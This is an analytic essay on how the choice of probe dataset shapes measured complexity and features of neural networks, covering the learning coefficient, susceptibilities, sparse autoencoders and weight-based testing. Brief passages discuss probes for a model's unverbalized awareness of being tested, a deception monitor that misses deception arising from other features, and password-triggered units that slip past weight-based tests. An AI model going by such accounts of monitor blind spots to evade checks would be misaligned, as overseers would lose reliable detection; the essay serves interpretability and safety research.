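# How the Choice of Probe Dataset Determines Measured Model Complexity and Structure

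## What a probe dataset is and how it enters a measurement

A probe dataset is a set of inputs, sometimes labeled, on which researchers run a trained neural network to measure it. They use probe datasets to estimate how complex a network is, what its parts respond to, and how closely it resembles another network. Measuring the same network with a different dataset often changes the result, and researchers disagree about what such a change means.

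A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input (an image, a sentence, a single number) into an output by multiplying, adding and applying simple nonlinear functions, layer by layer. The intermediate results are called activations. Activations change with the input while the weights stay fixed, so anyone who measures activations has to choose some inputs first.

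Training sets a network's weights. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over many examples. These examples come from a probability distribution called the training distribution. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on AI alignment, argues that this distribution shapes the internal structures that develop in a model. After training, a researcher runs the finished network on a probe dataset and records the results, without changing its weights. The examples in the probe dataset come from a probe distribution, which may differ from the training distribution.

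The probe dataset is typically not the training dataset, often for practical reasons. According to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which makes the same observation, researchers had chosen probe datasets almost entirely by whether they came with concept labels. The practice continued in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which used ADE20K, a dataset with labels for objects and their parts, to describe neurons in image networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs.

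Measurements that use a probe dataset fall roughly into three families. Geometric measurements describe the shape of either the cloud of points that the activations form or the loss landscape around the trained weights. The local learning coefficient (LLC), a complexity measure, describes the loss landscape, and its definition in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) depends on the data distribution. Influence-based measurements estimate how a network would respond if the data changed slightly. They include the susceptibilities that Baker, Wang and colleagues compute for single components of a language model in *Structural Inference* (2025). Probing measurements look for recognisable information in the activations, either by checking which inputs activate a neuron or by training a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that predicts a label from activations.

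### A network that computes |x|

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the problem. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(x) and the second computes ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The output is their sum, which equals |x| for every number x. Here are the network's activations on two small probe datasets.

| Probe inputs | Activations (first unit, second unit) | Outputs |
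|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | 1, 2, 3 |
| −2, −1, 1, 2 | (0, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 0) | 2, 1, 1, 2 |

On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the second unit outputs zero, so the activations span one dimension and deleting the unit changes no output. The network looks like the identity function, which returns its input. On −2, −1, 1 and 2, the activations span two dimensions, and deleting the second unit changes the outputs for −2 and −1 to zero. The intact network's outputs on these inputs match |x|, which rules out the identity.

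The loss landscape also changes with the dataset. Suppose the correct answer is |x|. If the data are 1, 2 and 3, changing the second unit's output weight to any value, or its input weight to any other negative value, leaves the loss unchanged. If the data include negative inputs, most of those changes raise the loss. A complexity measure based on how much room the weights have at low loss, such as the LLC, is therefore lower for the same network on the first dataset.

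Large networks have silent units too. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran Meta's OPT models on over 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, program code and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. They offered two explanations: either no input can activate these neurons, or the neurons respond to patterns so rare that the sample contained none. We can rule out the first explanation for the |x| network by looking at its weights, since an input weight of −1 means that the second unit activates on every negative number, but a model with 66 billion weights is too large for such a quick check.

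Later work still defines a dead neuron by its activity on a sample. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as dead if it stays at zero through one training step of just over a million tokens. More than 30% of neurons met that test at the recommended setting. With the weights held fixed, adding more text to the sample could lower the count but not raise it.

### Four ways in which data enter a result

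Many measurements are averages over inputs, so the proportions of the probe dataset matter even when the kinds of input stay the same. If a fraction p of the inputs to the |x| network is negative, split evenly between −1 and −2, deleting the second unit produces a mean squared error of 2.5p. This error is 0.25 when a tenth of the inputs are negative and 1.25 when half are. An importance score based on it therefore depends on p as well as on the unit.

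The same holds for circuits, the subnetworks that researchers pick out as responsible for some behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) writes the importance of a part e of the network as an expected value,

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)],

where x is an input, x′ is an altered version of it for comparison, and S is the importance score for that one pair. Researchers cannot see the whole distribution of pairs, so they take the mean over a finite sample. A circuit found this way is "not solely a product of the model": it also depends on the distribution someone chose and on the luck of the draw. Yet researchers in this area seldom report how uncertain their circuits are.

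Leaving out a kind of input is a worse problem than including too little of it. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. If negative numbers are rare but inside the support, a larger sample or a different weighting will reveal the second unit, but neither will help if negative numbers are outside it. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an older example from neuroscience. Researchers first studied the neurons of the retina with simple bars and gratings, and so missed that some of these neurons are sensitive to a foreground moving against a moving background. Natural images have gaps too. Shape and texture are so closely correlated in photographs that people and image networks can seem to recognise objects by the same feature when they rely on different ones.

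Text datasets can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to represent song titles in one text collection and dated historical events in another. They attribute this partly to common text collections covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

Changing the labels can change a result even when the inputs stay the same. Take −2, −1, 1 and 2 again and label each number by its sign. The first unit minus the second is positive for the positive numbers and negative for the others, so a linear probe can classify them perfectly. Now label the same numbers by whether their absolute value exceeds 1.5. The sum of the two units separates these classes perfectly, and its direction is at right angles to the earlier one. The last layer passes only the sum to the output and discards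 the sign, so a linear probe for sign finds information that the rest of the network never uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that one must think carefully about what follows from finding information in a network.

Label frequencies also differ between probe datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the label "dog" on 12.0% of the images in Pascal, a common probe dataset, and on 0.5% of those in ADE20K. They suspect that such gaps help explain why the two datasets led to different explanations of the same network. Labels also don't always come from people. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines whether a language model's internals register that a prompt is a test. For this study, researchers trained six linear probes on reasoning text labelled by another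 AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so any consistent error in those labels passes into the linear probes.

The remaining instruments must be fitted to data before they can measure anything. The single best direction for the activations on inputs 1, 2 and 3 is the first unit's axis, (1, 0). Applying that direction to the input −2, whose activations are (0, 2), gives a reading of zero. The second unit is active on this input, but the instrument does not detect it because it was fitted to data on which that unit was inactive. A full description of such a measurement therefore names both the dataset used to fit the instrument and the dataset it is applied to.

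The fitting dataset can be very small. Besides the six trained classifiers, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* covers four linear probes, each the difference between the average activations on test prompts and on ordinary prompts. One was computed from sixteen pairs of prompts, one from four of those pairs, and the other two from a single pair each. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, are separate networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from an enormous number of activations.

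### Whether the number changes and whether the network does

Changing the probe dataset from 1, 2, 3 to −2, −1, 1, 2 raises the dimension of the activations from one to two. The network's weights stay the same, and so does its response to any particular input. For example, the number 2 produces the activations (2, 0) in both datasets. We can check whether a measured number changes by measuring again, but it is much harder to say whether the number described the network alone or the network together with the data.

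A property is data-independent if the weights and architecture alone determine it, and data-conditional if it has a value only once someone has specified a probe distribution. The second unit's input weight of −1 is data-independent, and so is the fact that the network computes |x| over the whole number line. The dimension of the activations and the error of 2.5p are data-conditional. They are not arbitrary, since two researchers who agree on the distribution will agree on the values. A data-conditional property can also have the same value on different datasets. For example, the dimension is one on both 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, but only because neither dataset includes negative numbers.

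A new result on new data can mean that the old data failed to reveal something real about the model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) contains a theorem to this effect. If a simplified explanation of a model has nearly the same loss as the model on the training distribution but is wrong in an unlikely region, shifting some weight toward that region reveals the explanation's error without changing the model. "The network is the identity function" is such an explanation of the |x| network. If 1% of the inputs are negative, again split evenly between −1 and −2, the explanation's mean squared error is 0.1, which is easy to overlook. If half are negative, the error is 5.

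But a new result can also be a different description of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept the task fixed and drew the input tokens from different frequency bands, some common and some rare. Its methods returned circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation. Someone who saw only the circuits might have concluded that the model uses a separate mechanism for rare tokens.

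The position paper *Position* (2026) proposes a way to tell such cases apart. An account of a real mechanism should predict behaviour under controlled shifts that keep the mechanism intact and break the competing shortcuts. The identity account of the |x| network fails on negative inputs, while the account with two ReLU units still holds. For a large network, though, someone still has to think of the shift that would expose the error.

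People agree on the toy network's arithmetic but disagree about which of these facts should count as the network's own complexity or structure. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, assumes that a model uses a definite set of features regardless of the data used to study it, and treats dependence on the data as a flaw in the methods. One reader replied that the same weights might be safe on one distribution of problems and unsafe on another, so no one can judge safety without describing the distribution. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) deliberately changes the distribution to find out which parts of a model matter for which kinds of text.

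An intermediate position is that the network's own property is its whole pattern of responses across different choices of p. The value 1.25 for the |x| network requires a particular p, but the weights alone determine the rule that gives a value for every p. Baker and colleagues borrow a definition from condensed matter physics that fits this idea, in which internal structure is whatever causes the patterns in a system's responses to outside disturbances. Under that definition, a single measurement samples the structure at one point.

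## The view that structure exists only relative to a data distribution

The most developed case for treating a network's structure as relative to a data distribution comes from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe has worked out this theory over more than two decades for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and their colleagues at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, apply it to language models. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents the theory as a way to relate data to the structures inside models.

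These researchers mostly express the view through their definitions, which support the claim that a network's complexity and structure are undefined until someone specifies a data distribution. *You Are What You Eat* quotes a plainer statement by Chris Olah, who studies the internals of networks and wrote in 2015 that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". His statement may be weaker than the definitions, since it could mean only that data are a practical help in understanding a model.

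### What the learning coefficient needs

The theory's central measure of complexity is the learning coefficient, λ. The LLC is its version for one trained set of weights. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, defines λ for a trio: a statistical model, the true distribution of the data, and a prior, which is a distribution over parameter settings before any data arrive. The true distribution q comes in at the first step. For each parameter setting w, one computes

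K(w) = E_q[log q(y|x) − log p(y|x, w)],

which is how much worse the model p predicts than the truth does, on average over the data. λ then describes how fast the region of small K shrinks as the threshold for "small" falls. Without q there is no K, and so no region to measure.

In one of Kurumadani's examples, λ depends on q even though the model and prior stay the same. Someone picks one of two coins at random, tosses it twice and counts the heads. The model has two parameters, one for each coin's chance of heads. If both coins are fair, λ is 3/4. Making one coin slightly more likely to land heads and the other equally less likely hardly changes the distribution of counts, so that direction in parameter space contributes only half as much to λ as an ordinary parameter. If the true chances are 0.3 and 0.7, no such direction exists and λ is 1, the ordinary value for two parameters. Halving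 the threshold on K leaves about 59% of the region in the first case and 50% in the second.

In the coin example, changing the truth also changes the best parameters, whereas a trained network's weights stay fixed. One could try to define a coefficient for the trained network alone by treating its own predictions as the truth. This fixes the correct output for each input but not how often each input occurs, which still affects the coefficient, as the |x| network's lower LLC on positive inputs showed.

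The definition of λ requires a data distribution, but this argument leaves open how much λ varies from one distribution to another. The definition also includes a prior, but the prior has no effect on λ as long as it gives positive density to every parameter setting that reproduces the truth. For regular models, in which one parameter setting fits best and the loss rises in every direction around it, the true distribution has no effect either, and λ is half the number of parameters. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) draws this contrast between regular and singular models and classifies neural networks as singular. In its experiments with small networks, λ rose as the truth became more complex relative to the model.

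Other complexity measures, such as the VC dimension, need no data distribution. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. In reply to a critic of singular learning theory, Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that λ depends on the whole triple and describes the average case, while the VC dimension depends only on the class of functions and describes the worst case. The worst case is not very informative for networks, since a network that generalises well from natural data can often fit random labels too. Two networks with the same architecture also have the same VC dimension, even if they learned different things.

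### No average without a weighting

K is an average over data, so its value depends on how the data are weighted. A neutral weighting could perhaps replace the data distribution, most obviously one that treats all strings of tokens as equally likely.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studies the Pythia language models, which have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and therefore about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens. Even on the generous assumption that a thousand different tokens could sensibly come next at every position, only about one in 10¹⁷ of these strings makes sense. For strings of 100 tokens, the figure is one in 10¹⁷⁰. A uniform average over all strings would therefore describe how the model behaves on gibberish.

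A uniform distribution over strings wouldn't be neutral either. It depends on the vocabulary, so it would be different for the small model that Baker and colleagues studied, which has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. It also depends on how one treats length. Among all strings of up to ten tokens, more than 99.99% have exactly ten, whereas Baker and colleagues gave every context length the same weight. If strings can have any finite length, no uniform distribution over them exists, just as none exists over the whole number line for the |x| network.

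I find no escape from this for averages, but plenty of questions about a network don't involve one.

Whether any input can activate a given unit depends on the range of inputs, not their frequencies. In models that meet certain conditions, λ can also stay the same when the proportions change but the support does not. Kurumadani shows that one can find λ for these models with "no need to take expectations", by checking whether certain random variables are linearly independent. Linear independence here depends on which outcomes have positive probability, not on how probable they are.

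Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *We should avoid the assumption of data-generating probability distributions in social settings* that no "true distributions" exist in such settings. Writing is a social activity, so on their argument the q for a language model is a collection that somebody assembled. Gordon and colleagues, for instance, drew 60,000 token sequences from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a large text collection, which gave legal documents the same weight as program code. This supports the argument about weightings, because it makes every q a choice, but it also implies that the "truth" in the triple is not a fact about the world.

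### From training data to trained network

The training distribution is special among these choices because it shaped the weights. Timaeus describes a correspondence between four kinds of structure: patterns in the training data, the shape of the loss landscape, the path that training takes, and the algorithms in the finished model. The data and the architecture determine the landscape by definition. The landscape and the training algorithm determine the path. The path determines which algorithms the model ends up with, and so how it treats new inputs.

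Experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, illustrate how training data affects what a network learns. Researchers trained the transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. The transformers memorised the relationships when the training data contained only a few distinct ones, and learned a general method of fitting when it contained many. At intermediate numbers, they first learned the general method and later replaced it with memorisation.

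*You Are What You Eat* explains this kind of switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Let Δλ be the extra complexity of the more accurate solution and Δℓ its advantage in loss. After n examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler solution as long as

n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ,

leaving aside smaller terms. If Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.1, the switch comes at about 650 examples. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, but the transformers changed over training steps much as this learner would over examples.

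The idea that a network's internal structure reflects structure in its data is not yet fully established, and Baker and colleagues adopt it as a hypothesis. *You Are What You Eat* also stresses that many weight settings can fit the same training data equally well but behave differently on other data, so the training data alone don't determine the network.

The correspondence between structure in the data and structure in the network concerns how structure arises, so it does not establish that structure exists only relative to a data distribution. Once training ends, the weights stay the same even if every copy of the training data is deleted. The data's role in forming the structure is a good reason to measure a network on its training distribution first, but the structure could still exist without reference to the data.

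### What the inputs stand for

You can't tell from the weights of the |x| network what x is. If x is the difference between two clocks, the network computes the size of their disagreement, and if x is an electric charge, it computes the charge's magnitude. Language models receive numbers that stand for tokens, and nothing in an unlabelled row of weights marks it as the row for "dog". If the vocabulary is renumbered at random, the same weights produce nonsense. Watanabe, quoted in *You Are What You Eat*, makes the related point that a parameter in a singular model has no unique role, so a designer can't check the parameters to confirm that the model learned what the designer intended.

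This argument requires only a code, which contains less information than a distribution. A researcher can use a vocabulary list to look up which number stands for "dog" without knowing how often the word occurs. But such a list isn't always enough. An asterisk is a multiplication sign in algebra and an emphasis mark in formatted text, and Gordon and colleagues found that Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, responds differently to the two uses. To interpret that difference, a researcher has to know the contexts in which asterisks occur, but may not need to know their exact frequencies.

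### Structure as the cause of responses

Physicists often can't look inside a material, so they disturb it and study how it responds. Baker and colleagues draw on this practice when they define internal structure as the cause of patterns in such responses. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) illustrate the idea with a simulated magnet, a 20-by-20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They removed a column of spins to make a wall with a single gap, then picked one spin on the left and recorded how it varied with the total spin of each half. By a theorem of statistical physics, this covariation is proportional to each half's response to a small magnetic field at that spin. At moderate temperatures, the covariation with the left half reached at least 25 times that with the right. Someone who couldn't see the grid could infer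 from this difference that something separates the halves.

In the version for networks, the weights replace the spins, the loss replaces the energy, and a small change in the data distribution replaces the magnetic field. Researchers then estimate how this change would affect some quantity tied to one component, such as an attention head.

Gordon and colleagues compare this to spectroscopy, in which a molecule absorbs light at frequencies set by its normal modes, its characteristic patterns of vibration. In their analogy, the modes are patterns in the text. After a full stop, for example, some contexts favour a capitalised word and others a new line. How strongly an example follows such a pattern depends only on the data, while the strength of the response to the pattern also depends on the model. These modes therefore belong to the text, unlike a molecule's modes, which belong to the molecule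 being measured. This difference matters to holders of the view because it means that structure can be measured only where the text contains a pattern and the model responds to it.

### Does the view confuse a property with its measurement?

The simulated magnet also suggests an objection to this view. Near the temperature at which the whole grid becomes ordered, the ratio between the two halves fell towards 1, and the measurement no longer revealed the wall, even though it was still there. A network's structure might likewise exist regardless of the data, with some probe datasets revealing it better than others.

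The definition suggests this reading, since a cause is distinct from its effects. Yet Baker and colleagues then equate internal structure, to first order, with patterns in a table of responses that has one row for each probe distribution. The table records effects, so adding a row changes the table without changing whatever in the network produced the responses.

Elliott and Murfet separate quantities defined for a whole distribution from the estimates that researchers compute from finite samples. This distinction can be used to answer the objection that the view confuses a property with its measurement. More data and better sampling bring an estimate of λ closer to the value of λ for the distribution q, but no technique can give λ a value without specifying q. On this view, the distribution is part of the property, and the sample is used only to estimate it.

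The comparison with the magnet supports this reply. The wall helps determine the grid's energy before anyone applies a field. A network's counterpart to energy is the loss, which is an average over data, so replacing the Pile with different text changes the energy function itself. This is more like moving the wall than changing the instrument. Elliott and Murfet also describe their expected values as "structural coordinates" of the data distribution rather than of the network.

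The reply works for λ and susceptibilities, which are defined only in terms of a loss. It doesn't apply to facts that involve no loss, such as the input weight of −1 in the |x| network. Holders of the view can answer that a list of 14 million weights doesn't describe structure until someone decides which parts matter, usually by measuring how much the average loss rises when a part is removed. An opponent therefore has to find a way to simplify the list without using data.

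## The view that structure belongs to the weights alone

Once training ends, a network's weights and architecture fix its output on every possible input, so changing the probe dataset changes none of those outputs. People who locate structure in the weights conclude that if two probe datasets lead to different accounts of one network, the method is flawed, because a good method would find the same parts with either dataset.

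*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, takes a similar view. It defines understanding a network's decisions as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. The review also calls it undesirable that the entries of a learned dictionary depend on the dataset used to learn it. Murfet and Hoogland are among the authors despite their work on the opposing view, though not every author necessarily shares every opinion in the review.

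### Inputs that nobody sampled

If a network misbehaves on one input in a million, someone who tests 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, yet a billion inputs in ordinary use would produce about a thousand. If the failures lie outside the support of the probe distribution, as negative numbers did when the |x| network ran only on 1, 2 and 3, testing on that distribution will never find them. In both cases, the weights that cause the failures can still be inspected.

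Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, proved that reading weights can catch a fault that sampling inputs would almost certainly miss. They studied ReLU networks that take n yes-or-no inputs and return 0 or 1, and asked whether such a network returns 0 on every input. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large networks. Their approximate test picks a fixed number of input and hidden units at random, reads the weights that connect them, and checks this miniature network, with an adjusted output threshold, on all of its own inputs. With high probability, the test accepts every network that always returns 0 and rejects every network that is far from doing so. A network is far if no change to a fraction ε of its weights would bring the share of inputs with output 1 down to δ.

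The number of weights to read doesn't grow with the network. With 1,000 inputs, δ can be as small as 7 × 10⁻²⁸. For some of the networks that this test rejects, someone trying random inputs would need exponentially many attempts to see the network output a 1.

However, the guarantee only covers faults spread widely through the weights. A network with one unit that responds to a password can pass the test, because changing a few weights would repair it. The test also treats all inputs as equally likely. Czumaj and Sohler proved that if the inputs instead follow an unknown distribution, the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to n.

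Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate averages from the weights without running any inputs. They start from a formula for the input distribution and work out the approximate means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations layer by layer. This helps most with rare events, because when an event's probability is below 1/N, an estimate from N samples is worse than guessing that the event never happens. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, their method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695 with a typical error under 30%. So far it has good guarantees only for networks with random weights. Its results also still depend on the choice of input distribution, even though it doesn't sample from it.

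### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue that researchers who study activations can mistake a property of the data for a property of the network. Their argument covers methods that break up the activations of one layer at a time, such as sparse autoencoders, the inspection of single neurons, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most.

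In their terms, features of the activations are whatever helps to explain the statistical pattern of the activations at a layer. One way to make this precise is to look for the shortest description of the activations. Features of the model are the units around which the network's own computations are organised. To find them, one would draw the whole network as a causal diagram, with one node per feature, and look for the features that give the simplest diagram. Someone could work out the features of the activations from recorded activations alone, without the network, but the features of the model also depend on what later layers do with those activations.

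This definition of features of the model doesn't quite justify the post's assumption that they are the same whatever data a researcher uses. A connection can matter on some inputs but not others, so the simplest diagram may depend on which inputs it has to cover. A researcher could require it to cover all possible inputs, but almost all strings of tokens are gibberish, and the simplest diagram for gibberish may not be the simplest one for English.

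### Structure that the network never uses

The post's first example is a network that takes two numbers, x and y. In the data, every pair lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. Its activations still lie on a curve because they are transformed copies of the inputs. A researcher who sees this curve may think the network uses it.

A reader of the post suggested a simpler case, a layer that only rotates the plane. Suppose it rotates every point by 90 degrees, sending (x, y) to (−y, x), and the probe inputs all lie on the curve y = x².

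| Input on the curve | After the rotation |
|---|---|
| (−2, 4) | (−4, −2) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (2, 4) | (−4, 2) |

Each of these points takes two numbers to describe in ordinary coordinates. A dictionary with four entries, one in the direction of each point, needs only one active entry at a time, so a sparsity penalty favors it. The same is true after the rotation, with the four entries turned by 90 degrees. A transcoder, a dictionary method that predicts a layer's outputs from its inputs, could therefore learn four features, each mapped to its rotated counterpart. But the layer consists of the four weights 0, −1, 1 and 0, which contain no information about the curve. If the probe inputs were (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) instead, one dictionary entry would be enough, and the layer would be the same. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that basic transcoders have this problem,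 as do crosscoders, which fit one dictionary to several layers at once.

Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher who has worked at Apollo Research, gave a language-model version in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* (2024). He considers a model trained on the Pile without Wikipedia, and a sparse autoencoder trained on that model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia. He expects the autoencoder to find a feature for Wikipedia's citation format, even though the format was absent from the model's training data and the model has no direction dedicated to it. He objects to features that appear only because a concept is common in the autoencoder's text, but not to features that are missing because the text lacks the concept. Using the model's own training data wouldn't solve this problem, since a model doesn't necessarily use every concept that is common there.

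One reader suggested testing a supposed feature by changing the activations along it and checking whether the output changes as expected. This can reveal that the network ignores the feature. The rotation shows why the test needs a control. Pushing the input along (1, 2) moves the output along (−2, 1), so the "feature" has an effect, but a push of the same size in any other direction moves the output just as far. Without that comparison, the test would not show that the directions taken from the curve have no larger effect than others. Someone replying in the same discussion agreed that interventions give some evidence about causes, but asked how they could distinguish the network's own feature from another direction very close to it.

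### More than one dictionary for the same activations

Even when the network uses the structure in its activations, it may divide that structure differently from a learned dictionary. In the post's example, activations trace a curve through ten dimensions. A sparse autoencoder with 500 entries might assign each entry a short stretch of the curve. The network might use only 100 directions, dividing most of the curve more coarsely than the autoencoder does but a few stretches much more finely. Those stretches matter for the network's task, but they can't be identified from the curve alone.

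*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that accurate reconstruction alone is not enough to distinguish between different explanations of the same activations. Dictionaries can also differ when the data is the same. In one experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, autoencoders trained on the same model and text, but from different random starting weights, shared only 30% of their features.

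Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about this view. They assume that activations are sums of features, that only a few features are active on any input, and that the features occur in enough different combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that the dictionary of these features uses as few active entries per input as any dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly. An exact dictionary with fewer entries in total must use at least twice as many active entries on some inputs. On their account, autoencoders trained on different text disagree because each recovers the features most common in its own text. In their tests on two text-embedding models, such autoencoders shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

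This is some support for a definite set of features, but the theorem is about describing activations and doesn't involve later layers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still treats it as an open question whether sparse autoencoders recover features that networks use or impose a convenient coordinate system. Older uniqueness theorems don't settle the question, because features in real networks tend to occur together, which violates the theorems' assumptions.

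A dictionary can also merge features that the network keeps separate. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape independently. A sparse autoencoder with four entries will learn the four combinations, because it can then represent each object with one active entry instead of two.

The autoencoder finds whichever description is sparser, though the network may use the other one. If k features are active in each of two groups, separate entries need 2k active at once and combined entries need k². Combined entries are therefore sparser when k is 1, and separate entries are sparser when k is 3 or more. Chughtai and Bushnaq used an example of this kind to clarify that they weren't claiming autoencoders always find combinations.

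One reader thought this was harmless because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, but that is true only if squares and circles are the only shapes. Neither combined entry fits a red triangle, while a layer that uses colour separately could still respond to it.

The same reader had first argued that the right features can be useful even when a method breaks them down differently from the network. The authors answered that one could defend raw neurons in the same way, since their values record the activations perfectly, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to turn such a record into the parts the network uses. The reader replied that it would already be a great achievement to know which human concepts a network represents, even without the exact structure it uses for them.

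Heimersheim gives a hypothetical case in which the difference matters for safety. An autoencoder trained on a language model playing the strategy games Risk and Civilization finds a direction that seems to represent strategic deception. The model has no deception feature, and the deception in those games comes from a feature for power dynamics. A monitor on the deception direction would then miss deception that comes from power dynamics in other settings.

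### Leftovers from approximating a function

Networks often build a function out of simpler pieces, and this leaves patterns in the activations that have no further use. In the post's example, ten ReLU units approximate x², but only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activations affects the output.

Three units are enough to see the problem. The function

ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

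equals x² when x is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The activations at these inputs are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). The output depends only on how far they extend along (1, 2, 2), the direction given by the output weights. PCA picks out roughly (1, 0.74, 0.33), which is about 36 degrees away. Moving the activations along (0, 1, −1) has no effect on the output at all.

The right direction is easy to read from the output weights here. It is much harder to find in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons, because the groups of ten have to overlap. The useless directions may also look meaningful, since they are active on some of the same inputs as the useful ones.

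A reader noted that PCA finds the right direction in the x² example when applied to gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each activation. In the three-unit network, the gradient is (1, 2, 2) for every input. This counts in the post's favour, because gradients contain information about later computation that activations lack. In a deeper network, though, the gradient depends on which later units are active, and therefore on the input, so anyone using gradients there still has to choose a probe dataset.

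### Methods that are close to data-free

Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest three remedies: guessing in advance how the network organises its computations, using information from several layers, and breaking up the weights directly. Apollo Research was already trying the third, now known as parameter decomposition.

Another reader thought that the post's examples were evidence mostly against methods that rely on a dataset, and less against studying activations. Heimersheim agrees, and favours experiments on activations that are "close to data-free". He had earlier proposed testing such methods by giving a researcher five real features and five invented ones. The researcher should be able to pick out the real ones without the dataset, using at most a single prompt.

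He thinks this is possible because of superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. A network that computes reliably has to suppress this noise while letting real features through. It should therefore respond more strongly to a push along one of its own features than to an equal push in a random direction. A researcher looking for such directions needs a starting input, but not a large collection of text.

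Heimersheim looked for "dataset-independent evidence" for features in an interim report on activation plateaus (2024). He later lost some confidence in one of its two main results, because his choice of random directions for comparison may explain much of it. He has since reported that language models do respond somewhat differently to plausible feature directions, but that searching for the directions with the strongest such response also finds pathological directions.

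Heimersheim also expects methods that rest on mathematical structure to keep working as models change. A method that looks for human concepts will probably fail when a model develops concepts that people don't have. A method that relies on a mathematical regularity, and has worked on several generations of models, would fail at that point only if the regularity happened to disappear just then. This is a good reason to avoid human labels. But he counts sparse autoencoders trained on the full dataset among the mathematical methods, so his argument has little bearing on whether one can avoid data.

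### Knowing what the inputs mean

The reader who objected that nobody can judge safety without describing the distribution of problems also worried that a network may lose any information about its training data that doesn't help with its task. Its weights can then show which distinctions it makes, but they can't show on their own that it should make others.

The weights of the |x| network are enough to prove that x and −x give the same output for every number x, which no finite probe dataset could prove. If x is a bank balance, the network gives the same output for savings and for a debt of the same size, and whether that matters depends on a fact about the world rather than on the weights.

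That fact could be a rule specifying which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, rather than a probability distribution. Someone could then check the weights against the rule without deciding how often each input occurs. Wu and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where people can specify inputs and losses formally. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for ordinary text, so language model researchers still depend on examples to define safe behaviour.

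## The view that each network has a fixed pattern of responses to data

The view that structure depends on data and the view that it lies in the weights may each be partly right. M(w, q) is the result of measuring a network with weights w on a probe distribution q. Each result depends on both w and q, but the map from q to M(w, q) depends only on the weights and the measuring procedure. On the intermediate view, this map is a data-independent property of the network. A single probe dataset gives an estimate of the map's value at one q.

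Elliott and Murfet supply the mathematics for such a map, but not the view itself. For each data distribution, they average several quantities over many settings of the weights, favouring settings with low loss on that distribution. This gives one number per quantity, and the table of susceptibilities is the map's derivative. The researcher has to choose the quantities, the prior and how strongly to favour low loss. In practice, the average also covers only settings close to the trained weights. If it covered every possible setting, the trained weights would not affect the result, and the map would describe the architecture rather than one trained network.

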